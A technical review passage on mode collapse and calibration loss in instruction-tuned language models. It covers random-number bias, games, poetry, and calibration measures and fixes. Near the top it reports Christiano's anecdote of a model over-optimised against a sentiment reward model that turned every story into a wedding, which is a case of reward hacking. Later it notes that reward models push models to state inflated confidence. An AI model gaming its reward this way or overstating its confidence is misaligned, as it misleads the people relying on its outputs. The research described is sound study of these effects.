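The sameness also affected whole sentences. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often giving each token a probability above 99%. When janus changed words in the middle of a reply, the model adapted to the change and then often returned to the same ending, that it is up to each individual to decide. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. janus called this sameness mode collapse, a term from image generation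 for a network that produces only a few kinds of picture. But the bug example was less reliable than it looked. A reader who reran the question on its own found that the evasive reply began only about 36% of the time, and that asking for a clear and concise answer got a straight one more than 95% of the time.

The post also relates a story from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. His team had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The team gave the trained model only openings taken from fiction, and every continuation ended in a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano guessed that the reward model rated weddings as positive more confidently than any other happy event, so a wedding scored highest however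 the story began. The anecdote is second-hand, but it describes an extreme case of what the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

### The wrong training method

The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. Eleven days later, janus announced that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI then published its method, supervised tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, added that those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with very few from base models. If some of the earlier models had been trained with RLHF, supervised tuning on their outputs could have reproduced their behaviour, but OpenAI did not say whether they had.

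In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the work, replied that RLHF did not seem to cause more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. They ran janus's prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, unlike text-davinci-002, and the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts for a random number, they found no consistent difference in entropy between the base model, the supervised model and the RLHF model. On another prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy, although text-davinci-002 mostly failed to answer that one with a number.

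Another test used a story about a lawyer for a chatbot. janus had found it strange that text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out early, but davinci, which had no instruction tuning, did the same in six of ten attempts at a low temperature. Researchers need to test the base model before treating an odd habit in a tuned model as evidence about tuning.

The reply also argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF might even protect variety, because it has a KL penalty and supervised tuning usually has none. I don't find this very convincing. A penalty for moving away from the supervised model would preserve any narrowing that supervised tuning had already caused, and the three-answer example showed that the penalty can allow a good deal more narrowing. Also, two of the four prompts imitated a computer session, the one format in which janus had found the tuned model's answers to be evenly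 spread. The researchers described their experiments as early and invited others to find counterexamples.

### The most reasonable answer

Christiano thought that much of the narrowing was intended. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true, its developers want it to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the rest. He suspected that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give its temperature-zero answer wherever possible, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. Multiplying the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, by a constant would have a similar effect. A general lesson of this kind would carry over to prompts unlike any in the training data, where the narrowing had most puzzled janus.

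He also listed drawbacks. A weaker model may be unable to answer "Probably" and may just say "Yes" every time. Users sometimes want variety, for example when they pick their favourite from several drafts. RLHF has particular trouble with random numbers because the reward model scores one answer at a time. A single 7 is a good random number, and its score doesn't reflect that thousands of other users also got a 7.

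The formula for the ideal RLHF solution shows that a small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model picks a number. Suppose a starting model picks each whole number from 0 to 10 equally often, and labellers find 7 slightly more random-looking, so its reward is 0.2 higher than the others'. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of 7 against each other number by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share from 9% to 42%.

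Scaling up the logits is the same as lowering the temperature, which never changes the order of the options. But janus reported that the tuned model's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's. Christiano accepted that tuning must do something slightly more sophisticated than scaling, and scaling alone cannot explain the result for the number 97.

Gwern, a writer who had experimented with GPT models for years, made a different objection, that the March reply had measured the wrong thing. Token entropy shows how many ways a text could continue at the next step, but it is a poor guide to where the text ends up. Stories can differ in wording and plot and still all end in a wedding. A model that writes one fixed story but chooses freely between two synonyms at each of 20 places has 20 bits of entropy and can produce about a million versions, which a reader would call the same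 story. Gwern suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. One of the people who wrote the reply had already tried this and given up, because the method put completions that read alike far apart.

Gwern's main example was verse. ChatGPT could produce long stretches of rhymed quatrains, which impressed people when it came out, but it kept rhyming even when users told it to stop. The page *mode collapse* on Gwern's website lists this as an effect of instruction tuning, along with steering unrhymed poems towards rhyme. Gwern also found that text-davinci-003 was much worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poetry, and that both were less varied than davinci. That ordering fits the idea that RLHF narrows the range of a model's output, though the difference could easily be absent from a few graphs of next-token entropy.

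The proposed cause is that labellers can judge at a glance whether a poem rhymes, and most people like rhyme, so rhymed poems win comparisons. Since the model works with fragments of spelling and has no direct access to sound, the safest way for it to rhyme is to use only word pairs it has memorised. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this explanation against the labelling data.

Other people documented the habit. Gwern cites an experiment in which Sawicki and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is known for free verse. Even with 17 of Whitman's poems in the prompt, about three quarters of the results were still in regular rhymed stanzas. In another test from that year, 25 jokes accounted for more than 90% of the 1,008 that ChatGPT produced. Neither experiment included a base model, so neither shows that tuning caused the repetition. Some users found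 that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, wrote much more varied verse even though it had also been through preference training, which suggests that the feedback data was part of the cause.

### Llama 3.1 and the number 7

These disagreements were hard to settle on OpenAI's models because the training data was secret and, in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing code-davinci-002, the relevant base model. Open models allowed a cleaner test. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each size. Three came from the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after supervised tuning, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The fourth was Meta's own Llama-Instruct, which combined supervised tuning and DPO with rejection sampling, a method that keeps only the best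 of several sampled answers for further training.

Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, but the tuned models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even distribution, or more. All of them favoured 7, as people do. Of the four tuned models, Llama-Instruct was the most extreme, choosing 7 most of the time, and the model with only supervised tuning was the least extreme. Every 70B model's answers were less even than those of its 8B counterpart.

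The base models also chose 7 most often, by a small margin. So here, unlike with 97, tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, much as Christiano proposed. West and Potts also tested whether a higher temperature would undo the effect. For each tuned 8B model, they raised the temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base models', because much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers. This agrees with what janus had seen at a temperature of 1.9.

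When they asked for ten numbers in one reply, the picture changed. All the models became more even overall, and at 70B all three Tülu versions beat the base model. On the χ² measure, where lower is more even, they scored between 18 and 23, against 29 for the base and 44 for Llama-Instruct. (At 8B the base scored 14 and the tuned models between 52 and 129.)

However, sequences can use every number about equally often overall and still not be random. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The most common count was three repeats for both base models and zero for every tuned model. A sequence without repeats uses ten of the eleven numbers, which spreads them out evenly but makes the later ones easier to guess. After nine different numbers, the next is probably one of the two left. People also repeat numbers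 too rarely when they try to write random sequences.

Later work confirms the main result with more models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided sampling error by computing the probability of every number directly. The paper measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that gave usable answers, the tuned model was further from even. When Google's Gemma 3 4B chose a number between 1 and 30, the distance rose from 0.135 for the base model to 0.966 for the tuned model, which gave 17 a probability that rounds to 1.000.

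Ansari's results suggest that tuning does more than sharpen existing preferences. Base models already chose the two ends of the range less often than other numbers, and tuned models almost never chose them. But tuned models also almost completely avoided multiples of 10 between the ends, an aversion base models did not have. The models agreed on a favourite only in the smallest ranges. For numbers up to 100, the most common favourite was 42, but many models preferred another number. One weakness is that only the base models saw two worked examples with different answers, which may have encouraged some variety.

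The effect does not depend on RLHF. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) stated a distribution in the prompt, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, and measured how closely 200 separate answers followed it. After instruction tuning, the average distance from five such targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral 7B is a useful comparison with text-davinci-002 because its developers describe supervised tuning with no RLHF stage. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, supervised tuning increased the distance and the later stages increased it further.

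A Qwen model with trillions of extra tokens of code pretraining was slightly better at the task than the original base model, so further training in itself does not explain the decline. Base models are not good samplers either. All three failed on both targets with five unequal options, and the tuned Llama did better than its base on a 70/30 choice.

Jang and colleagues also found that a tuned model can state a distribution accurately but fail to follow it. GPT-4o's separate answers were 0.52 away from the targets on average, but when they asked it to write out the probabilities in one reply, the distance was 0.03. Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 leading models on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate requests for each, and ten of the models failed on every distribution. Asking for all 1,000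 numbers in one reply raised the median pass rate to only 7%.

### Games against an opponent who can see the odds

Random numbers matter little in themselves, so West and Potts also had the Llama models play two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time. In their version of hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place each round and the opponent searches one. The best possible score implies that there are seven hiding places, so a model that chose at random would escape six times in seven.

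The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities before each round. In rock-paper-scissors it played the move that would beat the model's most likely move, and in the hiding game it searched the most likely hiding place. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
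|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, though well short of random play. At 70B, the gap between the base model and Llama-Instruct was 35 points in rock-paper-scissors and 89 in hide-and-seek. Supervised tuning caused little of the loss in rock-paper-scissors, where most of it came with DPO, but about 50 points of the loss in hide-and-seek.

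To see why, West and Potts looked at the probability of the model's most likely move in each round of rock-paper-scissors. For the base models, it was usually near one half. Every tuned model gave its most likely move a higher probability than that in some rounds, and the 70B Llama-Instruct sometimes gave it a probability close to one. Tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern.

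These scores exaggerate what would happen in an ordinary game. A human opponent sees only the moves and would need many rounds to notice that a model plays rock half the time, whereas the program had the model's probabilities from the start and exploited them in every round. Those probabilities were also approximate, because they covered only the tokens that could begin each move, while the experimenters read the actual move from the text the model wrote. I still expect a person to beat a nearly deterministic player quite quickly.

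A random number generator would remove most of the problem. In rock-paper-scissors, a model with access to one could pick a number from 1 to 3 and play the matching move. In more complicated games, it would first have to work out how often to make each move. The result with GPT-4o suggests that tuned models can state such proportions well even when they follow them badly. West and Potts concede that a tool is enough for plain random numbers, which any programming language can supply. They add that predictability in games could be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are mostly useful in competitive settings, some of which involve deception.

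They also report that models with higher scores on a popular leaderboard did worse at these tasks, and suggest a trade-off between the two. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak because all ten models are versions of the same two base models, so the correlation mostly repeats the comparison between base and tuned models.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

For their last test, West and Potts chose poems, which a model can't hand off to a program as easily as random numbers. They asked three 70B models, the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model, to each write five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People then compared the 15 poems on each topic, two at a time, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The four topics and three qualities made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, or 720 in all. People judged each quality in a separate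 task so that one judgement would not influence another. West and Potts turned the comparisons into a ranking with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies RLHF reward models.

| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's poem was the most original on every topic but never the most pleasant. Preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who label training data have similar tastes, preference training would reward pleasant poems and give original ones no particular advantage. West and Potts suggest that this explains the tuned models' style.

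The tuned models' poems show the kind of sameness that Gwern described. One tuned model began all five of its poems about sleep with the word "Softly". In one set of five about coffee, three opened with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model's poems about sleep included a solemn verse in old-fashioned diction, an unrhymed one that starts "Sleep is a temporary death", and one in which peaceful dreams are waiting to be slept. Its winning poem about coffee starts with adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy.

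The contest was small. If the three models had been equally likely to produce the most original poem, a given model would have won all four topics by chance about once in 81 tries, so the result is probably real. But four short poems on everyday subjects are weak evidence about stories or longer verse. With 60 comparisons among 15 poems, each poem took part in only about eight. Counting winners also favours a model whose work is uneven, because one excellent poem is enough. West and Potts chose this measure deliberately, reasoning that people judge art by its best examples. Someone who asks for a single poem would care more about the typical one, and by that standard the base model did poorly, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference.

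### Training a model to follow stated probabilities

If tuning makes models worse at producing a spread of answers, different tuning might make them better. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, first released in May 2026) tested this on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Most were already tuned for chat, so the experiment tests whether more training can improve a tuned model and does not compare tuned models with their pretrained bases.

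The roughly 2,000 training prompts each asked for one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. They covered 24 types of distribution. The team kept 12 other types for testing, including some unlike anything in training, such as a distribution with four separate peaks.

They compared two methods. The simpler one trains the model, with the ordinary next-token loss, to produce a number drawn from the requested distribution. It repeats the same prompt many times with newly drawn numbers, because a single draw carries little information about the distribution.

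The other method calculates the right probability for every next token and trains the model to match all of them at once. Suppose the prompt asks for a whole number from 10 to 39, all equally likely, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each, and the second should be any digit with a probability of one tenth. In general, the target for a token v after the digits so far, p, is

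q(v | p) = P(answers that begin with p followed by v) / P(answers that begin with p)

where P is the total probability of those answers under the requested distribution. Training then minimises the KL divergence from these targets to the model's own next-token probabilities. Because each example contains the whole distribution at every step, 189 updates were enough, against 1,988 for the simpler method.

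Both methods worked about equally well. On the types of distribution held back for testing, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four for most models. Changing the temperature could not match this, since no setting gave the original models both valid answers and a good fit. The simpler method's success matters more for the argument about tuning, because the method is ordinary supervised tuning on many different answers to the same request. If that can widen a model's answers, then the supervised loss is not what narrows them, and the usual datasets, with one answer per request, are the more likely cause.

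Some of the benefit carried over to requests that didn't involve numbers. The team wrote 102 prompts asking for a random city, animal, food and so on, and sent each one 100 times. Qwen3 14B gave about 11 different answers per 100 requests before the extra training, and 49 after training with the version that matches every token. The number of different answers rose for eight of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. Eight of the 12 also improved on NoveltyBench, which rewards answers for both variety and quality. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B produced more distinct answers after training, but their quality dropped so much that its score fell.

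The training also made the models worse at some tasks, mainly arithmetic. Average scores on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, fell substantially. On a broader set of tests, some of the medium and large models improved, but most of the smaller ones got worse. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that thousands of examples answered with a bare number taught the models to write less working. If so, this is another alignment tax that depends on the choice of data, and adding examples with full working might reduce it. Most models predicted ordinary text as well as before or slightly better, so the training had not simply flattened all their probabilities.

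Baldelli and colleagues recommend a random number generator for a distribution that someone can write down, which takes less computation and is exact. Their method is for requests like "tell me a random city", where nobody has listed the possible answers or said how likely each should be.

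## GPT-4 and the loss of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be right. Calibration helps people decide which of a model's answers to check. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and much less so after post-training. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many open models and have a plausible theory of its cause. However, a model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to an answer, the share of its repeated answers that agree, or a percentage it writes in its reply, and tuning does not affect all three in the same way.

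### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a 90% chance of being right, and 35 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a 60% chance, and 30 of those are right. The model is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident at 90%, where only 70% of its answers are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such gaps to one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compute

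ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the accuracy and confidence are averages within the bin. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. This model got 65 answers right in all, so if it had given every answer a probability of 65%, its ECE would have been zero, but those probabilities would not have helped anyone choose which answers to check. Confidence helps with that only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

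### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the calibration of the base and post-trained models on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, using the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, and the post-trained model's was 0.074, about ten times higher.

The tuned model answered questions at least as well as the base model. On the multiple-choice parts of various exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5.

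The tuned model's ECE of 0.074 may understate its overconfidence in the answers it chose, because OpenAI's plots include all four options for each question. If a model is overconfident by 10 points in its chosen option, it must be underconfident by 10 points in the other three combined, so the average gap across the four is 5 points. If OpenAI also calculated the ECE over all four options, the tuned model's overconfidence in its chosen answers could have been around 15 points.

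OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's post-training beyond the use of RLHF, so the GPT-4 results don't show which stage worsened its calibration. GPT-4 is also several generations old, but newer results from open models agree with them. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. The ECE of the token probabilities was higher after tuning in all nine comparisons. Some increases were tiny, such as from 8.0 to 8.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions. But on MMLU, Mistral 7B's ECE rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points while its accuracy stayed at about 60%.

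### Why predicting text produces calibration

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so it is not surprising that training on next-token probabilities makes the answer probabilities accurate. Calibration on open questions is harder to explain, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with different probabilities, and nothing in pretraining requires the model to treat them as one answer.

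Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many replies to a question and group them by meaning. They take the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 replies mean Paris, the model answers Paris with 70% confidence. In this sense, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence.

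Now suppose that only 60% are right. A simple adjustment would lower the model's prediction loss. Whenever the model's confidence is 70%, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64 and rescales, which brings the confidence down to 60%. This lowers the loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

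The next step is to assume that pretraining has already found any simple change that would lower the loss. This is much weaker than assuming that the model predicts text as well as possible. A model can know very little about geography and still have no simple way to improve its predictions by being more or less confident.

A language model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on any wording. This adjustment is simple only if the model can already predict how likely it is to answer Paris. The theory therefore applies when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the link between loss and calibration, and give partial arguments for the other two steps.

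Reward training doesn't push a model towards calibration. Take a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a model that gives A and B in those proportions earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always gives A earns 0.60. So training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time. The KL penalty limits this shift to some extent, but the solution of the RLHF objective shows that it doesn't require calibration. A model could still be calibrated after such training, but there is no theoretical reason to expect it.

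Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often false.

### Tests on open models

They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, on base and tuned models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples, and each model gave 50 replies per question. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought).

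Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of those with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many tuned models were not well calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

To find out which kind of tuning was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. After supervised tuning, the model's calibration was close to the base model's, but the version then trained with DPO was significantly worse calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised tuning keeps the prediction loss and DPO replaces it.

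Chain of thought also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, even in base models, which went from well calibrated to underconfident. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start, so the theory no longer applies. To test this explanation, the team trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. When an add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was usually well calibrated.

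Underconfidence of this kind is fairly harmless. Suppose that on every problem, 30 of a model's 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 60%. The model is underconfident if the majority answer is used, but a single solution would be right 60% of the time, which matches the confidence. Overconfidence is more worrying, and tuned models that used chain of thought were overconfident on the harder mathematics problems, though underconfident on GSM8K.

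The claim that supervised tuning does little harm to calibration is disputed. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on TriviaQA at each stage of OLMo 2 7B's post-training and found that every tuned version was worse than the base model. The ECE was 0.163 after supervised tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after the final reinforcement learning stage. If these figures are right, supervised tuning caused most of the loss of calibration.

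Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement. Tan and colleagues measured confidence in a reply as the average probability of its tokens. If the first five tokens of a six-token reply are nearly certain and the last, the name, has a probability of 40%, the average is about 90%. A model that learns to answer in predictable sentences will therefore look more confident on this measure, even if it gives the factual tokens no higher probability. Nakkiran's grouping by meaning avoids this problem. The theory also predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and a supervised dataset covers far fewer questions than pretraining does.

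In one case, supervised tuning repaired calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers further trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on seven benchmarks, including examples in which it judged its own answers. With supervised tuning, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034. Further reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, without improving the confidence estimates. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more fine-tuning can largely correct the overconfidence of a Llama model trained with DPO.

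Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration either. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and it improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy. The usual rewards don't take calibration into account. Most benchmarks don't either, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that is only 30% sure still scores better on average by guessing.

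### Ten answers to the same question

When token probabilities are unreliable or unavailable, a common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This works only if the model varies its answers when it is unsure. *The Alignment Tax* describes a March 2026 test of this, which sampled ten answers to each of the first 200 TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1. A program then grouped similar answers into clusters. Qwen3-14B base averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the tuned version averaged 3.58. The tuned model's answers all fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

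If all ten answers are alike, their disagreement is zero whether they are right or wrong, so it can't reveal an error. The entropy of the token probabilities still varied on such questions, but it predicted errors only weakly. In a larger run on all 790 questions, its AUROC was 0.603 on questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster, compared with exactly 0.5 for disagreement between samples.

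The clustering was crude, though. The program put two answers in the same cluster if they shared at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters. "You can teach an old dog new tricks" and "You can't teach an old dog new tricks" therefore count as the same answer, while two correct answers in different words may count as different. Answers were also cut off at 40 tokens, which left little beyond the opening. In a check on 50 questions, the tuned model's average rose from 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200, so much of the original difference seems to have come from similar openings.

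The follow-up checks treat meaning even more crudely. A method based on embeddings found even more sameness, putting all the answers in a single cluster for 79% of the 790 questions. But when two embedding models judged the same answers from another tuned model, their cluster counts per question had a correlation of only 0.033. *The Alignment Tax* treats this as independent confirmation because both embedding models found a lot of sameness overall. However, they hardly agreed on which questions had varied answers, which a user would need to know, so the result looks more like a warning.

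The base model's score is also a problem, because if almost every question produces nine or ten clusters, disagreement can't separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't. A fairer test would group answers by meaning and compare how well disagreement predicts errors in the base and tuned models. The loss also seems to depend on the training recipe, since the same program counted 9.46 clusters for Llama 3.1 8B base and only slightly fewer, 9.31, for the final Tülu 3 version.

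### Confidence in words

A tuned model can state its confidence in words. This may be the best way for a chatbot to convey confidence, because most users never see token probabilities. It also fits Christiano's view that a tuned model should consistently answer "Probably" when it is fairly confident, which is fine if the things it calls probable usually turn out to be true.

Proskurina and colleagues tested this by asking each model for the probability that its chosen answer was correct. The table shows their MMLU results as percentages, with the ECE in percentage points.

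| | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 71.8 | 59.8 | 40.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 71.7 | 68.7 | 29.8 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 59.6 | 84.9 | 36.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 59.7 | 91.5 | 35.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.1 | 48.2 | 16.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 68.4 | 91.8 | 23.7 | 5.9 |

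The base models' token probabilities were very well calibrated, but the confidence percentages they wrote were not. Tuning lowered the calibration error of the written percentages in six of nine comparisons across the three tests, but they were never better calibrated than the token probabilities.

The tuned Llama's average stated confidence was between 90% and 92% on all three tests, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. On the easiest test, its ECE was 8.5 points, down from 33.0 for the base model. That large drop may overstate the improvement, because a constant confidence of about 90% would also give a fairly low ECE on an easy test.

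More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that in 13 of their 15 combinations of model and dataset, a tuned model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its average token probability. In OLMo 2, the post-training that followed supervised tuning made token probabilities less calibrated but stated confidence more so. On TriviaQA, the ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.163 to 0.212, while that of its stated confidence fell from 0.300 to 0.205.

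The two teams disagree even about the same model on the same benchmark. For the tuned Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, Tan and colleagues found stated confidence better than token probabilities (0.197 against 0.257), while Proskurina and colleagues found it worse (0.298 against 0.213). They used different prompts, so prompt wording may matter about as much as the choice of measure.

Reward models are one reason for high stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) that reward models tend to score an answer more highly when it comes with a high confidence score, whether or not the answer is good. RLHF then trains the language model to express high confidence. They reduced the effect by including confidence scores in the reward model's training data, so that it learned to score high confidence above low confidence only when the answer was good. Conversation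 also seems to bias confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Base models are often well calibrated, so developers can use one to recalibrate its tuned version. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give both models a set of multiple-choice questions and find the temperature at which the tuned model's probabilities best match the base model's. The method doesn't require the correct answers. Changing the temperature doesn't affect which option the tuned model ranks first, so its accuracy stays the same.

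The method uses only questions on which the two models give the same answer. When they disagree, the base model's probabilities reflect how likely its own answer is to be right and are a poor guide to whether the tuned model's answer is right. Including these questions makes the temperature too high. In an extreme case, where the base model gives the tuned model's answer a lower probability than random guessing would, the best match is an infinite temperature, which makes every option equally likely.

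On MMLU, the method reduced the ECE of a tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly below the 9.8 points from a temperature fitted with the correct answers. The two models can also be unrelated. Google's Gemma 3 12B base model lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

A successor called DiCal, originally Dual-Align, also uses the disagreements. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' predictions layer by layer in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. When the models agreed on the answer, their intermediate predictions were also similar, and the tuned model was just more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their predictions split sharply at a middle layer. For those questions, DiCal compares how steadily each model's support for its answer develops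 after the split, and chooses a temperature that makes the tuned model more like the base. The ECE of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B was 10.8 points uncorrected, 7.8 with the 2025 method and 2.9 with DiCal.

Both methods were designed mainly for multiple-choice questions, while BaseCal, from Tan and colleagues, works on short free-form answers. The tuned model generates a reply, and BaseCal uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the reply's tokens as the confidence score. The table gives the ECE for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions.

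| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's token probabilities | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Tuned model's stated confidence | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Base model's probabilities for the same reply | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The correction nearly removed the error on TriviaQA, but errors of 19 to 30 points remained elsewhere. Averaging over tokens still mixes confidence in the facts with confidence in the wording, and a base model may assign a low probability to a chatbot's phrasing whether or not the statement is true.

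To avoid running two models for each reply, Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. It worked almost as well, with an average ECE of 0.186 compared with 0.164 for the full method. This suggests that much of the information behind the base model's confidence survives tuning and that a simple calculation can recover it. The team did not test long answers or complex reasoning.

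### Which kind of calibration a user needs

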